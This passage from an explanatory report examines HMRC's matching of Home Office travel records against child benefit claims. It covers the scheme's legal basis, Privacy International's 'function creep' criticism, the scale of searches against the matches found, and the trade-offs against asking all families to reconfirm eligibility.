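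Marks wrote in September that the scheme had become part of HMRC's normal work, and that he expected total savings to be lower than the 2024 estimate. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has opened an inquiry, *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, and took written evidence until July. So far the scheme has had no visible effect on the national total for child benefit fraud and error, which the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026), published in November, again puts at £270 million. Marks expects a change to show in the accounts for 2027–28.

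### Border records as a test for family benefits

Privacy International's *HMRC 'function creep' means spying on your travel plans to block benefits* argues that governments expanded travel surveillance after the September 11 attacks to prevent terrorism, and that HMRC now uses it to decide who gets child benefit. It adds that the public had no warning, and that families had to defend themselves to officials who trusted the data more than they trusted the families.

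The complaint about purpose is strongest for passenger name records, which airlines create when someone books and can include addresses and payment details. Yet the National Audit Office describes the data as mainly advance passenger information, which carriers must provide under immigration law. Checking who has left the country is closer to immigration control than to counterterrorism. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Tomlinson (2025) said that HMRC "did not directly access" passenger name records. The Home Office may still have consulted them when it made the matches.

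Even a modest change of purpose can make a harmless error serious. Using the Home Office's travel records to check child benefit claims was enough to make them unfit, without any drop in their accuracy. A list of intended passengers is useful to a border officer because it arrives before they board. If one of them stays at home with a sick child, the error hardly matters. But to a benefits office, the same entry looks like a departure without a return, and the family loses its child benefit.

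HMRC had legal authority to obtain the data, contrary to the claim that officials simply took it. The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows public bodies to share data to tackle fraud and requires them to run a pilot first, which is a better safeguard than an informal arrangement between two departments. But the board that reviews such sharing considers whether departments may exchange the data, not how they treat people afterward. HMRC had no duty to tell the board when it dropped the employment check. The board now asks departments each year to declare such changes.

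The legal power also doesn't settle whether the search is proportionate. For the pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office the names, birth dates, addresses and national insurance numbers of 200,000 people, and only 4,262 produced a match. About 98% had their travel searched without being suspected of anything, and most presumably never knew. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other benefits, is reviewing whether the same travel data could also identify ineligible claimants, and HMRC has been looking at data from credit reference agencies for its own checks.

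HMRC's main defense of using travel records is that the alternative, asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm periodically that they still qualify, would bother everyone. Parents of 16- to 19-year-olds in education already do this. Reconfirmation would need no travel data and would treat frequent travelers like everyone else. It could also reveal changes that flight records can't, such as a child moving in with the other parent.

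But people forget to answer letters. The 14,400 eligible families in the first rollout were about 0.2% of all families receiving child benefit. If more than 0.2% failed to reconfirm by mistake and lost their payments, the general check would hurt more families than HMRC's check did. At 1%, 69,000 families would lose their payments. Someone willing to deceive HMRC could also tick the box from abroad.

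These figures favor targeted checks, provided HMRC asks parents before it stops their payments. They don't rule out asking all parents occasionally. A single question when a child turns eight would halve the longest period without contact, and HMRC could send reminders instead of stopping payments when a parent doesn't reply.
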